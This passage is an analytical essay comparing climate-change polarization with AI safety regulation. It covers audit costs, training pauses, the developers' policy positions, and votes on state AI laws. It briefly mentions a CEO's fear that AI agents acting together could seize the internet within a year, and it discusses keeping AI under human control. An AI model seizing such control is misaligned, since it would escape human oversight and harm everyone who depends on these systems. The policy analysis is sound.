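The political scientists Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested both ideas. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of skepticism about climate change, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then used a computer to count messages from each party's leaders in news coverage. In its simplest form, a test of this kind fits an equation such as:

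skepticism now = a + b × (skepticism last quarter) + c × (Democratic messages last quarter)

If c is positive, skepticism tends to rise after Democrats speak up, even after accounting for how skeptical people already were. Researchers can reverse the equation to check whether opinion predicts what politicians say. According to Big Think, messages from Democrats in Merkley and Stecula's data came before rises in Republican skepticism, but changes in opinion did not predict later messages.

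The two researchers' *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, from the Breakthrough Institute, gives more of the numbers. Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate coverage around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and in more than half by 2014. Democrats at times featured in more than half of the stories, while Republicans dropped to less than 10 percent. At least 90 percent of Democratic messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republican messages were mixed. Fewer than 20 percent cast doubt on the science under George W. Bush, and over 40 percent opposed the science or climate policy in Barack Obama's second term.

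Gore was especially prominent after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. The following year he appeared in nearly a quarter of network broadcasts and more than half of Fox News stories about climate change. Three quarters of Republicans disliked him. In a survey experiment with about 3,000 people, Merkley and Stecula also found that Republicans became more skeptical after reading that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

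The experiment is better evidence of cause than the news counts, although its participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and do not represent the country. Democrats talked most about climate change when they were preparing to legislate, so Republican voters may have been reacting to the prospect of an expensive law rather than to what Democrats said. The news counts also leave out advertising and private pressure from donors. Merkley and Stecula accept that organized denial may have influenced Republican officeholders but doubt that it reached many voters directly.

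They have good evidence for that doubt. People and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25 percent of climate articles between 1984 and 2014. The share of coverage that stressed uncertainty fell from nearly 45 percent during the Kyoto debate to about 10 percent by 2014. The Kyoto figure fits Howland's description of a battleground. But the partisan gap widened as that share fell, so mainstream news coverage that cast doubt on climate science can't explain the later widening.

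Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution. Many conservatives reject the scientific consensus on both, but politicians argue about climate far more. Tesler found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no effect on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should have mattered about equally for both.

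He also found that in the 1990s, when people heard about global warming mostly from scientists and the media did not yet present it as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe the scientists. This is some of the strongest evidence against the idea that conservative values lead naturally to skepticism about climate science.

### Experiments with Republican messengers

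Republican messengers might persuade Republicans on climate change if Democratic messengers repel them. Researchers test this by randomly assigning each person a version of a statement, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what they read. RealClimate (2016) describes an experiment using paragraphs that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. The researcher credited each paragraph to a fictional Republican former congressman or to a Democrat. Varying both the argument and the messenger lets researchers compare their effects.

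Tesler's national survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that more agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. The Breakthrough Institute article also cites work in which statements from Republican leaders who accepted climate science reduced denial among Republican voters.

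Changing only the argument has had less effect. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of climate messages and found that most messages had modest effects or none, and that some made Republicans less concerned. Only one of the studies tested what happens when people also hear the other side. It found that a message denying climate change lowered belief in it, while appeals to economic opportunity or national security had no effect.

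Party cues in ordinary news may also be weaker than these experiments suggest. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) prepared two versions of each of 70 real articles about political proposals, one with the parties' positions and one without. Most people barely changed their policy views after reading the versions with cues. Real articles contain more information about the policy than typical experiments do, and their cues are less obvious.

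Skytte's result is evidence against the idea that voters simply obey their leaders. Leaders could still change opinion slowly, since someone who reads the news for twenty years receives thousands of cues, and many people may already know their party's position before the experiment begins. No experiment has measured the effect of such long exposure. Leaders probably have the most influence when an issue is new and complicated, as climate change was in the 1990s, and less once voters treat a position as part of belonging to their party.

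### The same science in other countries

Other rich countries also depend on fossil fuels and face damage from warming, yet most are less divided than the United States. *In Response to Climate Change, Citizens in Advanced Economies* (Bell, Poushter and colleagues, 2021) reports on Pew surveys of 18,850 adults in 17 economies. Pew asked how concerned people were that climate change would harm them personally during their lifetimes. The table shows the countries with the largest differences between left and right.

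| Country | Gap between left and right in personal concern |
|---|---|
| United States | 59 points |
| Australia | 41 points |
| Netherlands | 35 points |
| Canada | 30 points |
| Sweden | 30 points |
| New Zealand | 23 points |

Conservatives in most rich countries worry less than the left about climate change, but they don't usually dismiss it. The left was more concerned than the right in all 14 countries where Pew measured ideology. In ten of them, majorities on the left, in the center and on the right were all concerned. In the United States, 87 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 28 percent of conservatives.

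Some of the difference may come from the survey's methods. Pew interviewed Americans online and everyone else by telephone, and people may be more willing to give an unpopular answer online. Pew also asked Americans whether they were liberal, moderate or conservative, instead of asking them to place themselves on a scale from left to right. These differences in method are unlikely to account for a gap 18 points wider than Australia's. The order was the same in a different Pew survey a year later. According to ASLA (2022), the American landscape architects' society, 78 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans called climate change a major threat, compared with 91 percent of the Australian left and 47 percent of the right.

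Fossil-fuel production explains part of the ranking. The United States, Australia and Canada are all major producers, and the Netherlands long had one of Europe's largest gas fields. But Sweden produces almost no fossil fuel and was as divided as Canada, so the fossil-fuel industry may widen a gap that already exists for other reasons.

A country's overall partisanship explains less, since AI Impacts found no correlation across countries between it and partisanship over the environment. France and South Korea are about as partisan as the United States in general, but Pew found that the left and right in each country did not differ significantly in their willingness to change how they live and work because of climate change. In the United States, 94 percent of the left and 45 percent of the right were willing. The lack of a correlation is only suggestive because the comparison covers so few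 countries, and Pew's question about personal habits may miss disagreement over taxes and regulations.

Tesler also found that, among the countries compared, only in the United States did interest in politics predict both stronger doubts among conservatives and stronger belief among liberals. This suggests that American conservatives were hearing different messages from their leaders than conservatives elsewhere were. If conservative ideology led to skepticism wherever people thought hard about politics, the pattern should have appeared in other countries too.

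Concern has fallen in many rich countries since these surveys. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who called climate change a major threat dropped by 11 points in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Pew Research Center (2025). In 15 countries, people on the left were still much more likely than people on the right to call it a major threat.

### Britain's Conservatives change position

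For years Britain was the best example of a conservative party backing climate policy. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher became the first head of government to speak about climate change at the United Nations. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which sets binding limits on emissions, with almost no opposition. In 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the Act's target to net zero by 2050. Heninger cites the Conservative Party's continued support for environmentalism as evidence that conservatism did not have to turn against it.

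That support has since weakened sharply. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, arguing that it had made energy too expensive. By then the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that campaigned against net zero. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister who set the 2050 target, criticized the promise.

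British voters were already somewhat divided before this. In 2015, Pew Research Center's *The U.S. isn’t the only nation with big partisan divides* reported partisan divisions over climate change in Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia. Conservative leaders in Britain had supported climate policy for years, but voters on the left and right still differed on the issue.

Britain's experience suggests that leaders can keep an issue bipartisan for a long time but cannot guarantee that their successors will. It partly fits the cost explanation, because energy prices had risen sharply and the easiest emission cuts had already been made. Competition from Reform UK also mattered, which suggests that pressure on a party can come from voters and rivals as well as from its own leaders. If party cues work as Tesler describes, Conservative voters should become more skeptical over the next few years.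 If their skepticism instead rose mostly before October 2025, Badenoch was following her party's voters.

### Heninger's argument about alliances

Heninger argues that American environmentalism became partisan because particular people formed alliances with one party and neglected the other. He notes that Reagan and Thatcher wanted smaller governments but supported the Montreal Protocol and international work on climate change. In 1992 the Senate approved a general climate treaty with so little controversy that it did not record individual votes. Belief in small government therefore cannot have been enough to make Republicans oppose climate policy.

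In his account, environmentalists, climate scientists and Democrats in Congress formed the first alliance. Gore had studied under Roger Revelle, an early researcher on global warming, and in the early 1980s he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the hot summer of 1988, environmental groups adopted climate change as a cause that could unite their separate campaigns. Democratic senator Timothy Wirth wanted supporters of energy conservation to "ride the global warming issue". Environmentalists did not seriously look for a Republican equivalent of Gore, and in 1992 the Sierra Club and other groups endorsed Clinton and Gore.

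In 1989, fossil-fuel companies and several manufacturers formed an opposing alliance, the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and politicians before it closed in 2001. Some conservative think tanks published work by skeptical scientists, but most had no public position on climate change until 1996. Heninger thinks environmentalists might have won over some of these think tanks before then.

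He also blames badly designed policies. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units. It exempted solar and wind power but taxed nuclear power and hydroelectricity, which emit very little CO2. Exemptions for some industries weakened the tax and led more groups to ask for their own. Congress dropped it, and some members who had supported it suffered in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House. The Kyoto Protocol then included terms that the Senate had rejected unanimously.

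The dates support much of this. The partisan gap on environmental spending started to grow when the alliances were forming, and Republicans and Democrats divided over climate change as soon as Clinton campaigned for a treaty. Tesler's evidence also suggests that conservative opinion was not yet settled in the 1990s.

McCright, Xiao and Dunlap's results also fit party sorting, however, as The Society Pages points out. For parties that mirror each other, gap = (2s − 1) × d, where s is the share of each party in its own ideological camp and d is the difference between liberals and conservatives. This gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap's growth sorting could explain. The gap on whether warming had begun grew from 12 points in 2001 to 54 in 2026. If sorting alone caused this, d was at least 54 points throughout, so 2s − 1 was at most 12/54, or 0.22, in 2001. That means no more than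 about 61 percent of each party belonged to its own camp in 2001 and nearly everyone did by 2026. After two decades of realignment, the parties were probably more sorted than that in 2001, so liberals and conservatives must also have moved apart on climate.

Sorting also does not explain why the environment divides the parties more than other issues do. In a 2023 survey on 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress, the widest gaps between the parties were on the environment, at 47 points, and climate change, at 46, according to AI Impacts. The next widest gap was about ten points smaller. Something specific to these two issues must have added to the general trend.

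Heninger is less convincing when he rules out broad causes. He says the Republican Party did not significantly change its ideology between the 1980s and the 2000s, but Republicans in Congress moved to the right over that period. Their environmental scores were already well below Democrats' in 1990, before Clinton and Gore took office, though voters in the two parties may still have had similar views on spending then.

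Heninger also gives too little weight to attempts at cooperation with Republicans. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with George H. W. Bush on acid rain, and even a Republican as prominent as McCain won few of his party's votes for a climate bill in 2003. Heninger could reply that 2003 was too late. He may be right, but then a missed chance in the early 1990s mattered only because other forces soon made cooperation harder.

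Fossil-fuel interests are the most likely of those forces. Heninger notes that the industry had not previously favored Republicans strongly, so its alliance with them was partly a choice. But Republicans were friendlier to business and represented more oil-producing areas, and serious climate policy threatened the industry's main product. The industry would probably have looked for allies whatever environmentalists did. Its influence also lasted after the Global Climate Coalition closed. Dunlap and colleagues recount that in 2009 Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, helped turn Tea Party anger against climate legislation.

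Environmentalists could therefore have delayed or reduced the split by finding more Republican partners early, but they probably could not have prevented it. There is no way to test what would have happened in the 1990s if Gore had been a Republican. The closest comparison is Britain, where a Conservative prime minister raised the issue first and her party supported climate policy for more than three decades before its leader promised to repeal the main law.

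### The critics active on all three issues

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway show that some of the same scientists took part in organized efforts to cast doubt on the science of acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming. The physicist Fred Singer served on a panel that reviewed acid rain research for the Reagan White House, questioned the evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone, and later became one of the best-known critics of climate science. William Nierenberg, who chaired the acid rain panel, helped found the Marshall Institute, the think tank that led the early campaign against climate science.

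These critics made similar arguments about all three issues, stressing uncertainty and the cost of acting too soon. They may have helped Reagan delay action on acid rain, but Congress later passed the acid rain program and approved the ozone treaty by large bipartisan majorities. This suggests that scientists disputing the evidence are not enough to polarize an issue, since only climate change polarized.

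The critics had more help on climate change than on ozone. The Global Climate Coalition brought more money, more think tanks joined in, and Fox News began broadcasting in 1996. On ozone, the main CFC manufacturer stopped disputing in 1988 that a phase-out was needed. The comparison shows that a few dissenting scientists were not enough by themselves to polarize an issue, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a well-funded campaign.

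Republicans in Congress reopened the ozone question after they won the House. In 1995 Tom DeLay of Texas and John Doolittle of California introduced bills to repeal or delay the phase-out of CFCs, and Singer testified at a House hearing where critics questioned the science. The critics now had a sympathetic majority party and an audience increasingly suspicious of environmental regulation. But chemical companies had already invested heavily in substitutes, and neither bill became law. American production of CFCs for most uses ended on schedule at the end of 1995.

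## What AI safety measures would cost and whom they would help

Repealing the CFC phase-out in 1995 would have hurt the chemical companies that had already paid to develop substitutes. AI companies could gain a similar stake in safety rules, but whether they do depends heavily on the rule. Proposals for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, range from publishing a safety plan to stopping training. The most expensive proposal could cost thousands of times as much as the cheapest.

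### Disclosure and outside audits

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and to report serious accidents, while an audit rule requires it to let outsiders check. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined the two. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

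*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough prices for such audits, "with very high uncertainty". A basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a longer, deeper one $1 million or more. Auditors with continuous access and specialized technical methods might cost several million dollars a year. Frontier developers can easily afford these prices. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training a leading 2026 model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to $5 million about every 40 minutes.

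Estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act vary widely, and project size probably explains much of the difference. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a large general-purpose model, whereas *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures as high as €400,000, or 17 percent of development costs. A cost of €400,000 is 17 percent of a project worth about €2.4 million but less than 0.1 percent of one worth €500 million. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules and wrote before the law was final, but even if compliance cost several times its highest estimate, the expense would be modest for a frontier developer.

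Critics suspect that official estimates are too low. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the free-market think tank AEI, used chatbots to estimate how long a developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act, a disclosure law. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. Chatbots are a poor source for this, and New York later amended the act, but the workload would be small even if the true figure were several times higher.

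The industry complains more about having to follow many state laws at once. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The figure doesn't measure the cost of any particular safety rule.

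Developers would pay their own auditors under most of these plans, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a client. Audits don't require a substitute product, because a developer can keep selling the model it has tested.

### Security requirements

Security rules aim mainly to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

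Protecting a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service costs much more than protecting it from a criminal gang. Developers already have good reason to guard their most valuable asset, so a legal requirement adds only the cost of security beyond what they would choose themselves. That added cost could be large if the law also accounts for the harm a stolen model might do to other people.

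Some companies publish their AI models' weights for anyone to download, and a rule requiring them to keep weights secret would ban these open-weight models. A coalition of 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. The coalition argued that limits would stifle competition and drive innovation overseas. Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign the appeal.

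Both companies mainly sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. If the law banned open weights, some users would have to buy access to closed models, much as refrigerator makers had to buy HFCs once they could no longer get CFCs. Of the measures discussed here, this one would come closest to giving AI companies what DuPont got from the Montreal Protocol. But declining to sign a letter is only weak evidence that a company wants the ban.

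### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected cost is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. If the developer is liable, it saves money by halving the risk if that costs less than $25 million a year.

This works only if the developer could pay. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its first public share sale that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Victims or taxpayers would then bear part of the loss, so a developer would have too little financial reason to prevent the worst disasters.

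Insurers also have little to base a price on. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Liability will therefore cost most developers little in an ordinary year, but it could bankrupt them after a catastrophe. Courts would also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no American assets.

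### Limits and pauses on training

Pausing the training of frontier models would be far more expensive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what a pause could achieve but measures the result in risk instead of dollars. During a pause, researchers learn how to make later models safer, while people remain exposed to the dangers of existing models. In the main scenario, a one-month pause at the start of a period of rapid progress lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by e^0.117, or about 1.12. A 50 percent chance would become 56 percent.

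The benefit of a pause shrinks the later it starts. Starting one after about 16 months makes things worse, because by then the existing model is dangerous and little future risk is left to reduce. The result also depends on how companies use their computers during the pause. If they move research computing to safety work, the first month is worth 0.255. If they use it all to serve customers, safety research proceeds at half its usual speed. Serving customers earns money, so companies would find it easiest to accept the kind of pause from which researchers would learn the least. All of these numbers depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

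Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much money a pause in training could cost an AI company. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It grew from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. A pause would not stop sales of existing models, but if it had kept revenue at the second-quarter level, Anthropic would have taken in $5.4 billion less in the third quarter. That is roughly a thousand times what a year of the most thorough audits might cost. The actual loss could be smaller, since demand for existing models might have grown anyway, or larger, since a long pause would also delay growth in later quarters.

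Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors were preparing to value the company at $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion in November, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The spending commitment and the valuation make sense only if the company keeps growing quickly.

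Federal export restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models on June 12, 2026, and the company restored it on July 1. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in the following quarter. Because the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, that growth is weak evidence of how a long pause in training would affect the company.

CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, whereas Anthropic earns most of its revenue from Claude. For a frontier developer, a long pause would therefore be more like a CO2 limit for a coal company than a CFC ban for DuPont, although the developer could keep selling its existing models.

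| Measure | Cost to a large developer | Who pays | Substitute the same companies could sell | Would a US law bind foreign rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | About $300,000 to several million dollars a year | Developers | None needed | Perhaps those that do business in the United States |
| Security requirements | Varies with the attacker, and partly money they would spend anyway | Developers | Closed models, if the law banned open weights | No, unless their governments adopted similar rules |
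| Liability | Little in most years, possibly ruinous after a disaster | Developers and insurers, then victims or taxpayers | Safer models, if insurers charged less for them | In principle, but courts could rarely collect |
| Pause in training | Possibly billions of dollars a quarter | Developers, their investors and suppliers | Only the models they already have | No, without an international agreement |

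If cost decides whether an issue divides the parties, audits should be able to win votes from both, while a long pause in AI development should either divide them or fail to win support from either.

### What the developers asked for

Most leading American developers now call for some regulation of themselves. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. The table gives their positions on the two most important questions.

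| Company | Who could stop a dangerous release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, possibly with auditors assigned at random |
| OpenAI | Unclear, though a federal center would test models | Yes |
| Google | Nobody directly, but developers would certify major new models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yes, once a year |
| Microsoft (2023 plan) | A regulator that licenses models | Only as part of licensing |
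| Meta | Nobody, since it rejects review before release | Not mentioned |

Meta disagrees most clearly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes that developers share their models and technical staff with the government during training. He says delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. In 2025 Meta also refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainties, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

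Anthropic has gone furthest in the other direction. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California disclosure bill, saying that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet within a year, possibly within six months (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*).

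Anthropic's private proposal to Congress was weaker than its public one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would also override some state laws. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

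OpenAI published a plan for federal rules on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI and the same week as the Obernolte-Trahan draft (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The timing resembles that of DuPont, which also began to favor limits when it expected the government to act. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits that pattern less well, because Washington was then trying to discourage AI regulation, though California was already close to passing a law.

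In November, Anthropic and OpenAI joined eight other AI companies and six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

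### Political spending on both sides

AI companies and their executives are also spending money to elect candidates who disagree about AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival, Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

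Their best-known contest was over Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A committee funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and he lost. But Leading the Future backed candidates from both parties, spending more than $1 million on a Democratic House candidate in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

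The White House objected to this approach. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* recounts that a person familiar with Donald Trump's thinking called an AI group's hiring of a Democratic operative "a slap in the face". Fossil-fuel companies also had allies in both parties before they came to rely mainly on Republicans. If presidents punish companies for helping the other party, AI companies may have to choose one party too.

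In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races lost, including a Republican senator in South Carolina on whom its network had spent over $2 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Brockman had already backed out of giving another $25 million. Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against each of two House candidates, a Democrat and a Republican, who both lost. These results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI rules. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

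### Does any developer have DuPont's incentive?

DuPont stood to gain from the ozone treaty because the treaty bound foreign rivals and created a market for more expensive products. AI audits don't bind foreign rivals or create such a market, since they introduce no new product and don't raise the price of existing ones much.

A rule can still help a large company if it costs smaller rivals proportionally more. If audits cost $5 million a year, they take 1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. David Sacks, who used to oversee AI policy at the White House, made a related objection to Anthropic's draft, saying that a lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and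 hurt startups, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

Supporters reply that the rules exempt startups. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover only companies that have very large models and either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defense of an early version of the California bill, adds that training a model large enough to be covered would cost tens of millions of dollars, which few new companies could afford. Compliance might also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests that some rules could take effect only once AI can do most of the paperwork, which would reduce the advantage of large firms.

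The reply is convincing as long as the thresholds stay high, but Congress could lower them later. It is less convincing for medium-sized developers or for companies that release their model weights for free.

Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic is weakening the rules to protect itself. The blogger thezvi argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company seems more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of it being unable to enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a later bill by Obernolte and Trahan. He also saw a possible reason to limit emergency powers, which a president who disliked a company could abuse. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the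 Pentagon that February.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and left out some of what the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that federal law should override state safety laws only if it sets a very strong standard. He promised to clarify which powers states would keep. The company also said it would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from picking the most lenient auditor.

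Anthropic most resembles DuPont in its position on slowing development. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company, but says that any slowdown must apply across the industry. DuPont likewise wanted limits that bound its competitors. An industry-wide pause would let a leading developer keep selling its current models without worrying that a competitor would overtake it. But the developer would still have to pay for the computing it had ordered, and DuPont never faced a loss on that scale.

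It is hard to tell whether Anthropic supports oversight out of self-interest or conviction. It gave $40 million to a committee that favors oversight, but a reputation for safety may also help it win business customers. Its motive would be clear only if it had to choose between safety and profit, as a company would if it slowed down alone. Anthropic has refused to slow down alone, but it could be sincere about safety and still reasonably fear that less careful rivals would take the lead.

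### Montreal and Kyoto as models for AI

Some researchers cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that countries can agree to give up a dangerous technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses it as a precedent for an international body that would develop advanced AI while national moratoria restrained everyone else. The strongest similarity between ozone and AI is the small number of companies involved, since only a handful train frontier models. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* argues that ozone was easier to address than climate change partly because fewer companies could block a deal. The article also praises the protocol's ability to tighten its targets as scientists learned more, which would be useful for AI because the technology changes every few months.

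AI lacks other conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. It warns that AI moves faster than environmental problems, involves more kinds of actors and matters more immediately for competition. Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) says that consensus, visible harm and replacement technology together made the ozone treaty workable, and that in environmental law, shared evidence came before obligations.

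A firm deadline might push companies to develop safer ways of building AI, as the ozone treaty pushed chemical companies to develop substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules they wanted to test, whereas nobody can yet specify an AI system that is as useful as a frontier model and reliably safe.

Scientific disagreement is the larger obstacle. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, contrasts two prominent computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio considers AI a potential threat to human existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S." If LeCun is right about the risk, a treaty like the one on ozone would have nothing to prevent. Perlo replies that countries began negotiating on climate change before scientists had settled the question. Countries also signed the ozone treaty before scientists had explained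 the ozone hole, but scientists had already measured it. AI researchers have no comparable measurement of how likely a catastrophe is.

Competition with China could make an AI treaty more like the Kyoto Protocol, which did not limit China's emissions. An American AI law would have much the same gap, even though nobody proposes to exempt China. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* argues that no system of rules can succeed without China, the only country besides the United States with real frontier capability. Applications in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese open-weight models, which rules for Western developers don't cover. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, but customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a model.

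If American developers alone had to pay for audits, they would lose almost nothing to Chinese rivals, but if they alone paused for several months, they could lose much of their lead. Zuckerberg's warning about a one-month delay is therefore a better argument against pauses than against audits.

The United States might also achieve more by acting alone on AI than it would have on climate. If the most dangerous models are American, rules for American companies would reduce the risk even if China did nothing, at least until Chinese developers caught up. A lasting agreement would need both governments. In autumn 2026 twenty countries and the European Union signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States and China did not. The United States rejected centralized international control at the UN Security Council, though it had separately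 agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

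## Votes, polls and visible incidents on AI

An agreement with China and most federal laws on AI would need support from both American parties to last. The timing explanation predicts that the parties won't agree, because AI reached Congress when they were already far apart on nearly everything. That has been only partly right so far. The Senate voted 99–1 on AI in 2025, and through 2024 Republican voters worried about AI more than Democrats did. Since then, Democrats have become more worried than Republicans, and a Republican White House has opposed most regulation.

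### Votes on state AI laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. Its best-known votes concern preemption, which means using federal law to override state law.

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. All 29 Republicans supported the moratorium and all 24 Democrats opposed it, according to Radical Compliance's *GOP Moves Ban on State AI Laws*. Republicans put it in that year's budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it. The gap between the parties' votes on the moratorium was 100 percentage points in the House committee and 2 points in the Senate seven weeks later.

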